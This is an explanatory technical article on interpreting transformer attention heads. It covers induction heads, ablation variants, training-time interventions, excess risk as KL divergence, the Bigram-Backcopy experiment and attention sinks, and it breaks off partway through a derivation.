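# Finding out what attention heads do by intervening during training and measuring excess risk

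## Attention heads, ablation and the questions a training run can answer

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is predicting the next word. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, and newer models have many more. Training adjusts all of the model's weights together to reduce prediction error, without anyone assigning jobs to the heads, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each head does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this.

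A model computes explicit weights that show where each head directs its attention, so plotting them is a natural first step. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how this approach lost credibility around 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most-attended tokens often changed little, while removing barely attended ones sometimes badly damaged the output. So researchers began disabling heads and measuring how much worse the model became. Michel and colleagues disabled the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most mattered little.

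Most such interventions take place on a finished model. Fewer take place during training, and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same head.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a decoder transformer assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and training reduces the average loss over a large amount of text. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

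Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h'),$$

leaving out the normalisation steps. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at each position by one more matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The additive structure is what makes ablation, the disabling of a component, such a natural experiment: one can drop a term from the sum and see what the rest produces.

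The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same small network, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ with $\sigma$ a nonlinear function, to each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so researchers studying how a model uses its context usually start with the heads.

A head has four weight matrices. From the residual vector $h_t$ at position $t$ it computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V h_t$. The attention weight from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$ (or to $t$ itself) is

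$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds to the residual stream

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

The query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. A researcher can therefore hold one pair fixed while changing the other. The attention weights sum to one at every position, so a head must always attend to something.

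### The induction circuit

The best-studied behaviour of attention heads is completing repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. A transformer with two layers of attention can make this prediction with a pair of heads.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one step back and writes what it finds there into the current position, so the residual stream at B now contains the information that A came before. In the second layer sits the induction head. At the second A, its query encodes the current token, and its keys encode the preceding token that the first head wrote in. Writing $e(x)$ for the embedding of token $x$, the part of the score that matters is

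$$q_t \cdot k_s \approx \left(W_Q\, e(x_t)\right) \cdot \left(W_K W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, e(x_{s-1})\right),$$

and training can shape these matrices so that the product is large when $x_{s-1}$ and $x_t$ are the same token. The induction head then attends to B, copies it, and raises B's logit. A standard single layer cannot do this, because a head's score depends only on the contents of the two positions it compares, and without an earlier head the position of B holds no trace of A.

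*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior rather than their weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't complete a memorized phrase.

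The usual summary of the attention half is the prefix-matching score, which some papers call the induction score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give it explicitly for $N$ tokens shown twice in a row:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{s=2}^{N} a_{N+s-1,\,s}.$$

With five tokens A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, and the formula uses the attention from there to position 2, where the first B is. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the right token. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens repeated once, while Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens in four copies and averaged over ten such sequences.

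A high prefix-matching score is not enough to show that a head is an induction head, because the formula doesn't include the head's output. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores.

To test how well the two-head account describes real models, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised rules, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. An exact "look one token back" rule reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token reversed about 65% of the increase, and adding two-token matches reversed another 10%. The textbook account of the induction head is therefore right in outline but leaves about a quarter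 of the effect unexplained.

### Two changes in the same stretch of training

Induction heads became a test case for causal methods because of what Olsson and colleagues, then at Anthropic, observed during training while studying in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's use of information in the prompt to predict better without any change to its weights. They measured it with the token-loss difference, which is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. A model that benefits from more context has a larger difference.

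Across 34 transformers, this quantity rose abruptly from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, had neither the induction heads nor the jump. Changes in individual predictions were also consistent with induction heads. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

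Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but they also noted an alternative. The model may first learn to chain heads across layers at this point in training, and that ability may produce induction heads along with many other mechanisms, some of which are actually responsible for in-context learning. The timing would look the same under either explanation. For their largest models, they also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), which makes a coincidence in time weaker evidence.

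"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lists co-occurrence as one of six arguments, separate from two that rely on interventions, co-perturbation and ablation. Co-perturbation means changing the architecture so that induction heads form at a different time, then checking whether in-context learning shifts with them.

### Ways of disabling a head

Every ablation replaces the head's output $o_t(x)$ on a prompt $x$ with another vector $\tilde{o}_t$, and the variants differ in which vector they use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formalises the general procedure. The researcher computes everything upstream of the component normally, sets the component to the chosen value, and runs the rest of the model from there. The researcher then compares the resulting loss with that of the unmodified run.

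**Zero ablation** sets

$$\tilde{o}_t = 0.$$

The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. This can inflate the measured effect, because the rest of the model may never have received a zero output from that head during training.

**Mean ablation** sets

$$\tilde{o}_t = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} o_t(x'),$$

the head's average output over a set of prompts $D$. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, this removes only the information that varies across those prompts and leaves in place whatever is constant. If every prompt in $D$ is an English sentence, the average still carries the fact that the text is English.

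**Pattern-preserving ablation** takes two passes. The researcher first runs the model normally and saves the attention weights $a^r_{t,s}(x)$ of every head $r$, then runs it again with

$$\tilde{o}_t = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a^r_{t,s} \leftarrow a^r_{t,s}(x) \text{ for all } r.$$

Later heads still attend to the same positions as before and lose only the content the ablated head would have passed along. This choice matters a good deal for the induction circuit, because the previous-token head works by steering another head's attention. Ablating it this way leaves the induction head still attending to B. Olsson and colleagues used this variant for their main results.

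**Activation patching** takes the replacement from another run:

$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t(x') \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde{o}_t = o_t(x;\, \theta'),$$

where $x'$ is a different prompt and $\theta'$ are the weights of a different checkpoint. With two prompts there is a choice of direction, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) sets out. Putting values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which components break the behaviour, and putting clean values into a corrupted run shows which ones restore it. If a researcher repeats the patch with many corrupted prompts and averages the results, the method becomes resample ablation. That is not mean ablation under another name: *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that one averages the activations and the other averages their effects, and in a nonlinear network these come apart.

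These definitions are easy to get wrong in code. GPT-2's attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by a single output matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, which removed part of every head's output. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, that implementation's estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of 0.057 with those from correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

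### Three causal questions

If a correct ablation damages the behaviour, saying that the head is "responsible" for it could mean at least three things. Let $\theta_T$ be the weights after $T$ steps of ordinary training, $\theta_T^{-H}$ the weights after $T$ steps with head $H$ disabled throughout, $L$ the loss on the behaviour, and $L_{-H}$ the same loss with $H$ switched off.

1. Does this checkpoint need the head now? It does if $L_{-H}(\theta_T)$ is clearly higher than $L(\theta_T)$.
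2. Did the model need the head in order to learn the behaviour? It did if $L_{-H}(\theta_T^{-H})$ stays above $L(\theta_T)$ however long training goes on.
3. Did the head only change how fast the model learned? It did if both runs reach the same loss after different numbers of steps.

Zeroing a head in a trained checkpoint and zeroing it throughout training can give different answers about whether the model needs it. Suppose a model learns to continue repeated sequences with 95% accuracy by step 2,000, and head $H$ does the lookup. Zeroing $H$ at step 10,000 reduces accuracy to 30%, so the checkpoint needs $H$. A researcher then retrains the model from the same initial weights on the same data, with $H$ held at zero from the start. A neighbouring head takes over the lookup, and accuracy reaches 95% at step 3,000. The model can therefore learn the behaviour without $H$, but takes 1,000 steps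 longer. If the researcher had stopped the second run at step 2,500, $H$ would have looked indispensable, so a claim that a model "cannot learn" something without a component applies only to the length of the run tested.

Conversely, a head may be essential while a behaviour forms but play no part in it by the end of training. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm persists, and other work in which some induction heads later turn into heads of another type. Ablating such a head at the end of training would not reveal what it did earlier.

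Checkpoint interventions, which ablate or patch saved weights without further training, show only what a model needs at that checkpoint. Bajaj and colleagues recently ran such ablations on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.0042 with the single highest-scoring induction head ablated and 0.0002 with the top 100 ablated. Ablating 100 random heads from outside the top 300 raised the probability in seven of the eight models they tried. This is decent evidence that the finished Qwen model relies on its top induction heads to retrieve the next word in order, but more ablations would not settle how it acquired that ability. Olsson and colleagues ablated the heads of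 their small models at successive checkpoints, which shows when each head mattered, but each result still concerns a frozen set of weights.

To find out whether a model needed a head to learn, or whether the head merely sped up learning, researchers need another training run in which something is changed. In a training-time intervention, they keep the change in place while the weights update, so that the rest of the model learns under it, and compare the result with an untouched control run. They may disable a head, hold a set of activations at fixed values, or use a different architecture. Olsson and colleagues' co-perturbation argument relies on such an intervention, a modified attention mechanism that lets even a one-layer model form induction heads. The change can also begin partway through training. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, in which two continuations start from the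 same checkpoint and differ in a single factor, so they share everything that happened before the fork.

Tracking a progress measure takes fewer resources than either kind of intervention and is easy to confuse with them. A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a model's internals at successive checkpoints to follow a mechanism as it forms. The prefix-matching score is one example when plotted over training. In small networks learning modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for the general solution grew steadily through a long plateau, well before accuracy on unseen examples jumped. But the researcher doesn't change anything in the model or its training, so a progress measure has the same weakness as the original co-occurrence result. A common cause could drive both the number and the behaviour, even when the number moves first.

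One difficulty specific to training-time comparisons is deciding when a run has caught up. The control run is one reference, but it may not reach the best possible prediction, and on ordinary text nobody knows how far short it falls.

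## Excess risk, and a one-layer experiment that uses it

Synthetic data removes this difficulty. A researcher who writes the rule that generates the text knows the true probability of every next token, and can calculate the Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss any predictor could reach. The Bayes risk is above zero whenever the text is partly random. For example, no model can predict a fair coin flip with an expected loss below ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

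A model's excess risk is its expected loss minus the Bayes risk, so it is zero for a perfect predictor and positive for any other. A researcher no longer needs a control run to decide whether a run has caught up, because an excess risk near zero means the model has almost nothing left to learn.

### The link to KL divergence

For next-token prediction, excess risk equals the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $X$ be the context, $Y$ the token that follows, $p(y \mid x)$ the true probability and $q(y \mid x)$ the model's. The expected loss is the average of $-\log q(Y \mid X)$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(Y \mid X)$ gives

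$$L(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(Y \mid X)\right]}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid X)}{q(Y \mid X)}\right]}_{\text{expected KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy depends only on the data. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ matches $p$. The loss is therefore lowest at $q = p$, where it equals the entropy, so the entropy is the Bayes risk and the rest is the excess risk:

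$$R(q) = L(q) - L(p) = \mathbb{E}_X \sum_y p(y \mid X) \log \frac{p(y \mid X)}{q(y \mid X)}.$$

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls these quantities irreducible and reducible loss, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) calls the KL term excess entropy. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) derives the same identity for models that fill in masked tokens.

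Suppose that after some context the next token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the model gives each of them 0.5. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{entropy} &= -0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.500,\\
\text{loss} &= -0.8 \ln 0.5 - 0.2 \ln 0.5 = 0.693,\\
\text{excess risk} &= 0.693 - 0.500 = 0.193.
\end{aligned}$$

The KL formula gives the same answer directly: $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193$.

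Arora and Goyal use a well-known sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators again has a loss of 0.693 nats, but this time all of it is excess.

Copying is another case with no entropy. If the next token must repeat an earlier one, the right answer has probability 1 and the Bayes risk is zero. A uniform guess over 64 tokens gives the right answer a probability of 1/64, so its excess risk is ln 64, or 4.16 nats.

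Excess risk also penalises overconfidence, which accuracy does not. In the first example, a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 is correct 80% of the time, the highest accuracy possible. But whenever B comes up, its loss is 4.6 nats. Its expected loss is 0.929 and its excess risk is 0.429, more than twice that of the model that gave A and B equal probability.

### How a rare failure disappears in the total

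A data set usually mixes several kinds of prediction. Suppose the context determines which subtask $k$ a position belongs to, and let $w_k$ be the share of positions in subtask $k$. The overall excess risk is then a weighted sum,

$$R(q) = \sum_k w_k R_k(q),$$

where $R_k$ is the excess risk averaged over the positions of subtask $k$ alone. The loss and the Bayes risk split with the same weights.

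The weights can make a complete failure almost invisible in the overall loss. In a text where 99% of positions are ordinary predictions with an entropy of 2.4 nats and 1% require copying one of 64 tokens, a perfect model has an overall loss of 2.376 nats. A model that is perfect on the ordinary positions but guesses uniformly among the 64 tokens on the copying ones has a loss of 2.418. On a loss curve that started near 4.16, a difference of 0.042 is easy to mistake for noise, but the second model cannot copy at all, and its excess risk on the copying positions is still 4.16.

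The same dilution affects ablations. If a head only copies, and copying is rare, removing the head hardly changes the average loss, so the head looks unimportant. A researcher who knows the subtasks in advance can avoid this mistake by measuring the loss on each one separately. Nobody has a full list of subtasks for natural text, so the mistake remains possible there.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

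In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built a small experiment in which both the subtasks and the Bayes risk are known. They wanted to explain attention sinks, tokens that receive most of a head's attention but contribute little. The sink is usually the first token in a text. Their synthetic task, Bigram-Backcopy, produces sinks in a one-layer transformer.

The vocabulary has 64 tokens, each a character. Every sequence begins with a special start token. After 61 of the characters, the generator draws the next character from a fixed table of transition probabilities, which Guo and colleagues estimated from a small collection of Shakespeare. This is the bigram subtask. The other three characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the generator instead repeats the character that came just before the trigger.

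Suppose the current character is "h" and the table yields "e". Since "e" is a trigger, the next character must be "h" again. After this second "h", the table might yield "a", "n" and "t" in turn, and after the "t" the generator has to write "n". The sequence is now "hehantn".

These rules determine both Bayes risks. After a trigger, only one next character is possible, so the Bayes risk for copying is zero. After a non-trigger $v$, the Bayes risk is the entropy of row $v$ of the table, and the bigram subtask's Bayes risk is the average of those entropies, weighted by how often each character occurs. Guo and colleagues chose the three most frequent characters as triggers, so copying is common enough that a failure to copy would show up even in the overall loss.

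The model has one attention head followed by one MLP layer. This structure suggests that the head and the MLP will divide the work, although training does not force them to. The bigram subtask depends only on the current character, so the MLP can solve it. Copying requires information from the previous position, which only the head can fetch. Copying is easier here than in the repeated patterns that induction heads complete, because the character to copy is always one step back from the trigger. The head can therefore find it by position, without an earlier layer to mark the right place.

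Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,000 steps on 512 new sequences of 256 tokens per step, so it could not lower its loss by memorising them. The trained model came close to the best possible accuracy, and the results were consistent across random seeds.

### Zeroing the head and zeroing the MLP

They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured the excess risk on each subtask.

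| Component set to zero | Bigram subtask | Copying subtask |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near the Bayes risk | Near the Bayes risk |
| MLP layer | Close to random guessing | Clearly better than random guessing |
| Attention head | Unaffected | Worse than random guessing |

Uniform random guessing always has a loss of 4.16 nats, but its excess risk differs between columns. For copying, all 4.16 nats are excess. For the bigram subtask, the excess is 4.16 nats minus the entropy of the table.

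If Guo and colleagues had only zeroed the head and measured copying, they could not have concluded that the head does the copying. Setting a component to zero might disrupt the whole network, or copying might be the more fragile of the two skills, so that almost any damage would destroy it first. Zeroing the head left the bigram subtask unaffected, which rules out general disruption. Ablating the MLP ruined the bigram subtask but left the model much of its ability to copy, which counts against fragility. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern, called a double dissociation, in patients with different brain injuries.

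The two subtasks do not divide perfectly between the head and the MLP. Removing the head left the bigram subtask unaffected, but Guo and colleagues say only that copying without the MLP remained significantly better than a random guess. The MLP may well help at trigger positions, perhaps by making the head's output more decisive. The head makes copying possible, but full accuracy may take both components.

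These ablations were done on a finished model, so they show what the trained weights rely on. For copying, we also know that the model needed the head to learn, because it has only one head and one layer. Nothing else can carry information from the previous position, so a model retrained without the head could not copy reliably. We can rarely conclude this about larger models, because another head could take over.

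It is fair to say that the MLP handles bigrams in this trained model, but the ablation does not show that bigrams require an MLP. A transformer's residual stream carries each token's embedding straight to the output, and that path alone can hold a table of which character tends to follow which, provided the vectors are long enough. A model trained from the start without an MLP might therefore learn the bigram subtask quite well.

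### What "worse than chance" means

Removing a component can make a model perform worse than guessing. If the head had only supplied information, one might expect the model to go back to guessing without it, with a copying loss of about 4.16 nats.

A decomposition that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give for reducible loss helps to explain this. Write $q_X$ for the model's whole prediction in context $X$, and $c(q_X)$ for the frequencies with which tokens actually follow when the model makes that prediction. Then

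$$R(q) = \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q_X)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\, \text{KL}\left(c(q_X) \,\|\, q_X\right)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

The missing information is what the context reveals about the next token but the model's prediction doesn't capture. With 64 possible tokens, it can't exceed ln 64, or about 4.16 nats. If the excess risk on copying is higher than that, some of it must be calibration error, meaning that the model's probabilities don't match what happens. The ablated model puts too much probability on characters that don't come next.

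This is probably because the components learned together. During training, only the sum of their outputs had to be right. After an "e", the MLP and the embedding could favour a wrong character without increasing the loss, as long as the head favoured the correct one more strongly, but removing the head leaves that error uncorrected. In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues analyse mathematically, the MLP contributes nothing at triggers, and zeroing the head there would leave a uniform prediction. The trained network did worse than that, so the simplification can't be exact.

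The damage therefore overstates how much information the head contributed. A model trained without attention could learn which characters usually come before each trigger and would do better than a uniform guess, even though it could never copy properly.

A model can also have a worse loss than chance but better accuracy. For example, a model might give the correct character a probability of one half at 60% of the trigger positions and one in a million at the rest. Its average loss would be 5.9 nats, well above the 4.16 of a uniform guess, yet its top guess could be right more than half the time. This is possible because a few near-zero probabilities can dominate the average. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) truncates the KL divergence at a fixed level to keep extreme predictions from making the excess risk unstable. For an ablation, reporting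 accuracy next to the untruncated excess risk is more informative, because together they show whether the model no longer predicts the right character or is merely overconfident at some positions.

### Reading the training curves

Guo and colleagues also tracked the model during training. Excess risk on both subtasks fell to nearly zero within the first 1,000 steps, and it got there sooner on the bigram subtask. As the copying risk fell, the head began to attend more to the start token.

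Attention to the start token kept growing after both risks had flattened out. Guo and colleagues tracked this growth by measuring how far the start token's attention score exceeded the other tokens' average. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the step count. Its growth then accelerated, and the gap stabilised only around step 100,000. Over the same period, the start token's value vector, which determines what the head outputs when it attends to that token, kept shrinking.

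The excess risks show that the model had almost finished learning the task by step 1,000. Attention to the start token would have been a misleading measure of progress, because it was still growing at step 50,000. An ordinary loss curve would make it harder to establish that learning was nearly complete, because the curve could flatten at the lowest achievable loss or above it. Guo and colleagues attribute the continued growth to feedback between rising attention and the shrinking value vector. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model needs a sink to solve a similar task.

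Guo and colleagues rescaled every curve in the graph to run from 0 to 1, so that risks, attention weights and vector lengths would fit on the same axes. This makes it easy to see what rises while something else falls, but the heights no longer have units. If copying started at an excess risk of 4.2 nats and the bigram subtask at 1.8, a height of 0.05 would mean 0.21 nats for copying and 0.09 for the bigram subtask.

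Rescaling can also make an unsuccessful run look successful. A common method subtracts the curve's lowest value and divides by its range, so the lowest point always becomes zero. A run that stalled 0.3 nats above the Bayes risk would then look the same as one that reached it. Guo and colleagues state that both risks came close to zero and that the final accuracy was near-optimal, so their conclusion holds, but the rescaled curves alone could not support it.

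### Active and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token when it adds substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant when it adds very little. In the Bigram-Backcopy model, the same head is active on some tokens and dormant on others. On triggers, it attends to the previous character and copies it. On most other characters, it attends to the start token, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence, and so adds almost nothing. A head must always attend to something, so a token with a tiny value vector is a harmless target when no other token is useful. On a few inputs, triggers also acted as attention sinks, and in a model trained without a start token, triggers and delimiters seemed to take over that role.

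This suggests that a head is temporarily idle when it has a sink. Guo and colleagues tested whether this also holds in a large language model, Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but spread its attention over other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head raised the loss substantially on code and barely changed it on Wikipedia. Averaging the loss over both kinds of text would have hidden this difference, just as an overall loss hides a rare subtask.

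This result alone doesn't rule out that code is more sensitive than prose to any ablation. Head 28 in the same layer could help test this. Guo and colleagues found that it was more dormant on code and more active on Wikipedia, though its behaviour was harder for them to interpret. If zeroing it hurt prose more than code, the two heads together would give the same kind of evidence as the small model did.

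Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested whether attention to the first token is a good way to find inactive heads. They scored every head of 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families in 12 ways, using its attention weights, its value vectors or the size of its output. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a given score marked as inactive, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

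On average, 4.6% of heads could be zeroed in order of first-token attention while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other scores for each model, the figure was 12.2%. The gap was widest in the OLMo models. In the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter version, 1.5% of heads could be zeroed using first-token attention, compared with 19.5% using the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer. Output size was the most reliable guide overall. A sink therefore suggests that a head may be idle, but many idle heads have no sink, and heads with sinks can still matter.

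The 12.2% is probably a little too high, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best score for each model on the same test they used to report the result. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. The probability a model assigns to an answer can fall a lot while that answer remains the most likely one, so an unchanged score does not mean the heads contributed nothing to the predicted probabilities.

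### Why natural text has no known Bayes risk

Neither Guo and colleagues' Llama experiment nor the MMLU study reports excess risk, because nobody can calculate it for ordinary language. Calculating it would require knowing the true distribution of the next word in every context. A passage of several hundred words normally occurs only once in a corpus, so there are no other continuations to count. Estimating entropy from counts would therefore give zero for every unique context, as *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) notes. Arora and Goyal point out more generally that one cannot determine from a corpus alone how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is excess.

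A model's loss puts an upper limit on the entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models changed as they received more context. On general web text, the loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. This could mean that their loss has reached the entropy, but models with similar designs and training data could also miss the same patterns.

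Another approach is to extrapolate. Researchers train models of many sizes, fit a curve such as

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\eta}$$

to their losses, with $N$ the number of parameters, and treat the constant $E$ as the loss of an infinitely large model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets this constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as KL divergence. The trouble is that the answer depends on the formula. When *Scaling Laws for Code* fitted two different scaling laws to models of computer code, one implied a large irreducible loss and the other a loss close to zero.

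Even with a single formula, the uncertainty is large compared with the effects that interventions are meant to measure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text and repeat their analysis for values from 0.260 to 0.334. At just under five characters per token, which is typical for English, that range spans about 0.35 nats per token, more than the abrupt jump of about 0.25 nats in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads. An estimated floor is therefore little help in deciding whether a retrained model has fully recovered.

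### Measures that work without a floor

Researchers who study natural text use other measures, each of which keeps part of what excess risk provides.

**Loss change** is the loss with a component disabled minus the loss without the intervention, on the same text. The unknown Bayes risk is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$L_{-H}(\theta) - L(\theta) = R_{-H}(\theta) - R(\theta).$$

The difference in loss is therefore exactly the difference in excess risk, even though neither excess risk is known. This makes it a sound measure for ablating a checkpoint, and Guo and colleagues used it for the Llama head. It works equally well for comparing two training runs, but it can't show how close either run is to the best possible prediction. If a model trained without some head reaches the same loss as its control, both may still be far from the lowest possible loss, and more training might improve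 them by different amounts.

**Logit difference** compares two particular answers. It is the logit of a correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = \log \frac{q_{\text{correct}}}{q_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

In the Harry Potter passage where models mispredicted the first "Mrs Potter", a researcher could subtract the logit of "Dursley" from the logit of "Potter" after "Mrs". A difference of 2 would mean that the model gives "Potter" about 7.4 times the probability of "Dursley". This measure isolates one prediction from the rest of the text. It also suits the additive residual stream, because each head's direct contribution to the difference is a separate term in a sum, apart from the final normalisation step.

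But the logit difference ignores every token except the two it compares. Suppose an ablation reduces the correct token's probability from 0.4 to 0.004 and the wrong token's from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss when the correct token appears rises from 0.9 to 5.5 nats, which makes the model almost useless at this position, but the logit difference stays at 1.39.

**Token-loss difference**, Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, compares the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. The Bayes risk does not cancel here. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out, the loss at each context length is the entropy at that length plus a KL divergence, and more context can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged. Writing $H_n$ and $R_n$ for the entropy and the excess risk at position $n$,

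$$L_{50} - L_{500} = (H_{50} - H_{500}) + (R_{50} - R_{500}).$$

The first bracket is a property of the text, so it is there even for a perfect model. The second depends on the model and can be positive or negative. Suppose the entropy is 2.6 nats at the 50th token and 2.2 at the 500th. A perfect model then scores 0.4. A model with losses of 3.5 and 3.1 also scores 0.4, though its loss is 0.9 nats above the entropy at both positions. A model with losses of 3.2 and 2.5 scores 0.7, which is higher than the perfect model's score only because its predictions are especially bad at the start of a text.

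A rise in the token-loss difference can come from better predictions late in the text or worse ones early on, so researchers also need to report the two losses separately. Evidence also suggests that the measure mostly tracks copying, which is only one of the ways a model can use its context.

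## Why heads fall idle, and retraining with a changed architecture

In the Bigram-Backcopy experiment, attention to the start token kept growing long after both excess risks were close to zero. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of their one-layer model, small enough to solve by hand. It predicts how fast the attention should grow, and it implies that retraining the model with a different attention function should stop the growth.

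### The simplified model

When the current character $v$ is not a trigger, the MLP already supplies the transition probabilities $p_v$, so the head's output can't improve the prediction.

Suppose the context contains $M$ characters after the start token, and character $k$ appears $M_k$ times among them. The head gives the start token a score of $\alpha_v$ and every other position a score of zero. Its attention weight on the start token is then $e^{\alpha_v}/(e^{\alpha_v}+M)$, and its weight on each other position is $1/(e^{\alpha_v}+M)$. The start token's value vector is $\beta$, with one entry for each character in the vocabulary. Attending to character $k$ raises only that character's own logit, in proportion to a number $\xi_k$. The model's logits are therefore

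$$z_v = \log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha_v}\beta + s}{e^{\alpha_v} + M}, \qquad s_k = M_k\,\xi_k.$$

The term $s$ is interference. It pushes the prediction towards characters that are common in the context, though their frequency there is irrelevant to the bigram subtask. Training can't simply remove it by shrinking every $\xi_k$, because the head uses the same value vectors to copy characters after triggers.

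Guo and colleagues based three of these assumptions on the trained network. By about step 200, the bigram risk had nearly vanished, so they let the MLP output exactly $\log p_v$. Only a few attention scores differed much from zero, and each character's value vector pointed almost entirely at that character. The other assumptions make the mathematics tractable. The head and the MLP work in parallel with no normalisation, the loss at triggers is left out, and the counts $M_k$ are the same at every position. Training changes only $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, whereas the real model was trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update.

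### Why the attention keeps growing

Hold $\beta$ fixed with all its entries equal. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the start token now contributes nothing to the prediction. Only the interference remains, and the model predicts

$$q_{vk} \propto p_{vk}\, e^{\varepsilon s_k}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}.$$

The excess risk at $v$ is the KL divergence between $p_v$ and $q_v$. Expanding it for small $\varepsilon$ gives

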